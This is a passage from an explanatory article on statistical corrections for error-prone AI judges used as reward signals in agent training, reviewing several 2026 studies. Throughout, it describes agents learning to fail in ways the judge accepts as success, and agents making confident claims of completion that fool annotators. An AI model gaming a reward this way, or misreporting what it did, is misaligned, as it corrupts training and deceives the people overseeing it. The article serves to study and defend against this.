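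The study doesn't show whether the correction removes salience skew, because it has no separate error rates for different kinds of behavior. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest estimating error rates by type of task or application, which would help if the judge is more lenient about some applications than others. But the agent chooses how to attempt a task and doesn't choose its application, so removing the skew would require separate error rates for different ways of attempting the same task.

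### When training cancels the correction

Some training methods remove the correction entirely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts one of two answers, the raw rewards of 1 and 0 become +1 and −1, and so do the corrected rewards from the earlier example, 1.14 and −0.29.

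El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point this out and propose correcting the rewards but dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation of the *true* outcomes. Most of their experiments used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

With Dr. GRPO and two off-the-shelf reward models as judges, the correction raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems in all four combinations of language model and judge. The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2%, was for a small Llama model whose judge accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. On programming problems, with a judge that accepted 53% of wrong solutions, accuracy rose by 1.5 and 0.1 points.

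Here too, the correction mainly changes the scale. After Dr. GRPO subtracts the group average, the corrected reward is the raw reward multiplied by a constant, which is 1/0.588 = 1.7 for the judge just described. Multiplying the raw rewards by 1.7 would produce the same update, giving them more weight against the penalty for moving away from the original model.

A result from El Mansouri and colleagues supports this reading. They took perfect rewards and randomly flipped 10% of those for wrong answers and 20% of those for right ones. The Llama model reached 71.0% when trained on these noisy rewards with the correction, versus 65.7% with the perfect rewards. Removing noise can't make rewards better than perfect, but a larger scale could improve training. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularization.

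In one test with ordinary GRPO, they corrected the rewards and divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. By their own argument, this is equivalent to no correction, yet with one judge accuracy was 72.8% instead of 76.5%. They take this as evidence that a partial correction does harm. The 3.7-point drop looks more like the normal difference between two training runs, and it is larger than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points from the full correction in the same test.

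The audit took little work because the researchers created the failures themselves. They set aside a fifth of the problems, about 1,500, and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers. But a judge may spot an altered number more easily than a mistake in the model's own fluent reasoning, so this method may underestimate the false positive rate. A similar audit for agents would test the judge on obvious failures, when the main danger is failures that look like success.

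### Letting the error rates vary from case to case

A designer may not know which kinds of behavior the judge overvalues. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few reliable labels to train a small network that estimates the two error rates separately for each answer.

The network takes an answer as input and estimates e₋ and e₊. The formula for r̂ then converts the unreliable label into a corrected one. Training adjusts the network until the corrected labels resemble the reliable labels of similar answers. A reward model then learns from all the data, with each label's influence corrected by the estimated error rates. In the winter camp, the network could learn from the text alone that false positives are common when the agent hunts, without anyone defining wolf days as a group.

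Pan and colleagues tested this on three collections of rated answers. They kept 5% of the labels clean and flipped some of the rest at random, more often for some answers than others. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. R² is negative when the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Correction | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
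|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate error rates for each answer | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the rates vary. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of this, because the single-rate version also assumed that false positives and false negatives were equally common.

The correction also helped in training. Pan and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 0.665 on the HarmBench safety test when trained with the uncorrected reward model and 0.794 when trained with the corrected one. GRPO can't cancel this correction, because the correction changes which answers the reward model scores higher.

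These results are the best evidence that a few clean labels can correct errors that differ between cases. But the errors were simulated by flipping labels at rates that depended on another reward model's predictions. A real judge's skew may be harder to detect from the text, especially if the text omits what made the run fail. The network also can't learn about behavior missing from the clean labels, so those labels have to cover uneventful runs.

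### Correcting an average

Sometimes the designer only wants to know how often the agent succeeds, for example to choose between two versions of a policy. This is easier than correcting each reward. A method called prediction-powered inference estimates the success rate without needing separate false positive and false negative rates.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with other methods. Suppose the judge alone scores n runs, and both the judge and the auditors score another m. The estimate is

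success rate = (judge's acceptance rate on the n runs) − (average of verdict minus label on the m runs)

The judge accepts 67% of wolf days. For every 100 audited days, it makes 48 false positives and 1 false negative, so the average of verdict minus label is 0.47. The corrected estimate is 0.67 − 0.47 = 0.20, which equals the true survival rate.

The variance of this estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + [w − (p − θ)²]/m

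where p is the judge's acceptance rate, θ is the true success rate, and w is the share of runs that the judge gets wrong. The first term is small when the judge scores many runs. The second comes from the audit: verdict minus label is +1 or −1 whenever the judge is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the average of its square is w and its own average is p − θ.

An accurate judge reduces the number of runs that humans must audit. If half of all runs succeed and the judge errs 10% of the time in each direction, then combining 100 audited runs with 10,000 judged ones gives an estimate of the success rate with a standard error of 0.032. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take about 240 audited runs.

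A skewed judge can have the opposite effect. The table applies the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper to wolf days, again with 100 audited and 10,000 judged.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.040 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.052 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight on the judge | 0.038 |
| Formula for r̂ applied to the acceptance rate | 0.129 |

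Plain prediction-powered inference does worse here than ignoring the judge. A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

success rate = (average label on the m runs) + λ × (acceptance rate on the n runs − acceptance rate on the m runs)

Setting λ = 1 gives essentially the plain method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ on wolf days is about 0.25, which shows that the judge's verdicts add little.

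The formula for r̂ gives by far the least precise estimate because it divides by 0.35, which magnifies the uncertainty in the error rates. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this formula is always less precise than prediction-powered inference.

When labels are scarce, a designer can restrict the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the audited cases to compute an interval for each error rate, then finds the success rate that best fits all the data while keeping both error rates inside their intervals. This method adds a small bias but reduces variance, and it lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods.

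Estimating the rates separately for groups of cases raised that reduction to as much as 30%, with the largest gains when there were few human labels. Shen and colleagues grouped cases by the judge's confidence. If the judge were equally confident about the wolf and the fire, this grouping wouldn't separate them, so a designer worried about overvaluing drama should group by kind of event here as well.

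### From the average to the training signal

A corrected average can't serve as a training reward. Subtracting 0.47 from the reward for every wolf day would give the right average for wolf days, but it wouldn't identify which of the 67 accepted days ended in death. Subtracting one overall correction from every run would remove a uniform offset but leave the skew.

The corrected reward r̂ also doesn't show which individual judgments were mistaken. With separate error rates, every accepted wolf day earns 1.14 whether the agent lived or died. The correction makes the agent prefer the fire, but it doesn't help the agent learn which wolf hunts are safer, except where the judge's verdicts already distinguish them.

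Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the idea behind prediction-powered inference to the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. They start from Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The loss is low when the language model favors the answer that the judge or a person preferred. Their corrected loss is

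loss on the judge's labels − (loss on the audited pairs with the judge's labels − loss on the same pairs with human labels)

Suppose each pair consists of a wolf day and a fire day. The judge picks the wolf in 90% of pairs, while people pick the fire in 90%. The two losses with the judge's labels then cancel on average, leaving the loss with human labels, so training favors the fire.

This correction depends on the policy, unlike a constant subtracted from the rewards. A policy that favors the wolf has a low loss on the judge's labels and a high loss on the human labels, so the correction raises its total loss. The correction is zero for pairs where the judge and people agree. The designer doesn't need to define the groups, but the human sample has to include the kinds of pairs that the judge gets wrong.

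The human-labeled answers may come from a different model than the ones the judge labels. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each human-labeled pair by how much more likely the second model was to produce it than the first. These weights could become a problem for agents, because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. After hundreds of steps, a few trajectories could have very large weights and the rest weights near zero.

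Xia and colleagues report that this method and a related one did better than simply mixing human and AI labels for training models to write summaries, conversational replies and positive reviews. The results came close to training on all the available clean labels, though for some tasks another model replaced the human labelers. These tasks involve single answers, so how well the method works for agents is unknown.

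### When the agent changes

An audit measures the judge's errors on runs the policy produced at the time. Further training changes the policy, which tends to raise the judge's error rates above the measured ones.

Suppose an agent has 80 obvious failures, of which the judge accepts 10%, and 20 subtle ones, of which it accepts 90%. The false positive rate is (8 + 18)/100 = 0.26. Training discourages the obvious failures, which rarely earn a reward, but not the subtle ones. Once only 20 obvious failures remain, the rate rises to (2 + 18)/40 = 0.50, even though the judge hasn't changed.

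Suppose the false negative rate is 0.10 and the false positive rate has risen from 0.26 to 0.50. If the designer still corrects with the old false positive rate, failures will receive an average reward of (0.50 − 0.26)/0.64 = 0.38 instead of 0. An agent can then gain reward by failing in ways the judge doesn't notice, and the share of such failures may keep growing.

Sumyk and Kosovan measured the error rates once, before training, as did El Mansouri and colleagues. Both teams name more adaptive estimates as future work. *VLAW*, a robot study, trained its judge on human labels in the first of two rounds and reused that judge in the second, although the average success rate had risen from 46% to 74% in between. The researchers did keep collecting reliable labels by recording success or failure every time they reset the robot after a run. When someone has to handle each run anyway, labeling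 it takes little extra work.

In other settings, the designer can spread the labeling budget over the whole of training. Three audits of 200 runs each give less precise error rates than one audit of 600, but the last of the three measures errors on the agent's current behavior. The designer can also monitor the judge's acceptance rate for each kind of behavior without extra labeling, and changes in it can suggest when an audit is due. If the judge accepts more and more wolf days while the environment reward stays flat, the agent has probably found a behavior that only looks like success.

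Old labels are still useful for training a judge, but the designer should adjust for the change in the policy before combining them with new labels to compute current error rates. Prediction-powered inference likewise assumes that the audited runs are a random sample of the runs whose success rate the designer wants to estimate.

### Auditors who share the judge's preference

The corrections are only as accurate as the auditors' labels. The judge was trained on text that people wrote, so human auditors may share its tendency to overvalue dramatic behavior. If they do, they will mark some of the judge's errors as correct.

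Suppose auditors wrongly accept half of the 48 failed wolf days that the judge accepts. They then count 44 survivals per 100 wolf days instead of 20, and the corrected reward for wolf days averages 0.44. Adding auditors with the same preference or labeling more days doesn't help. If auditors agreed with the judge about everything, the audit would find no errors and the correction would change nothing.

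Nobody seems to have measured whether auditors of agents prefer dramatic runs. The closest evidence is that trained people make some of the same mistakes as judges. Many failures among Sun and colleagues' hard cases read like completed tasks, and the paper reports that they briefly fooled even trained annotators. The annotators had read the agent's reasoning, so a confident closing claim could have influenced them too.

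Auditors' judgments depend heavily on the question they are given. If asked "Did the agent do well today?", they may be swayed by a dramatic hunt, but they can look up the answer to "Was the agent alive at dawn?" When the outcome is visible in the environment, auditors should report it without judging the agent's behavior. When it isn't, they can at least inspect the final state before reading the agent's account of how it got there.

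The designer can also check the auditors by mixing in runs whose outcomes are already known, such as a spectacular hunt that ended in the agent's death and a dull evening that it survived. The designer can then calculate how often auditors wrongly accept failed runs, separately for dramatic and dull ones. If the two false positive rates differ, how dramatic a run is also biases the auditors, and the designer should measure that bias before using their labels to correct the judge.
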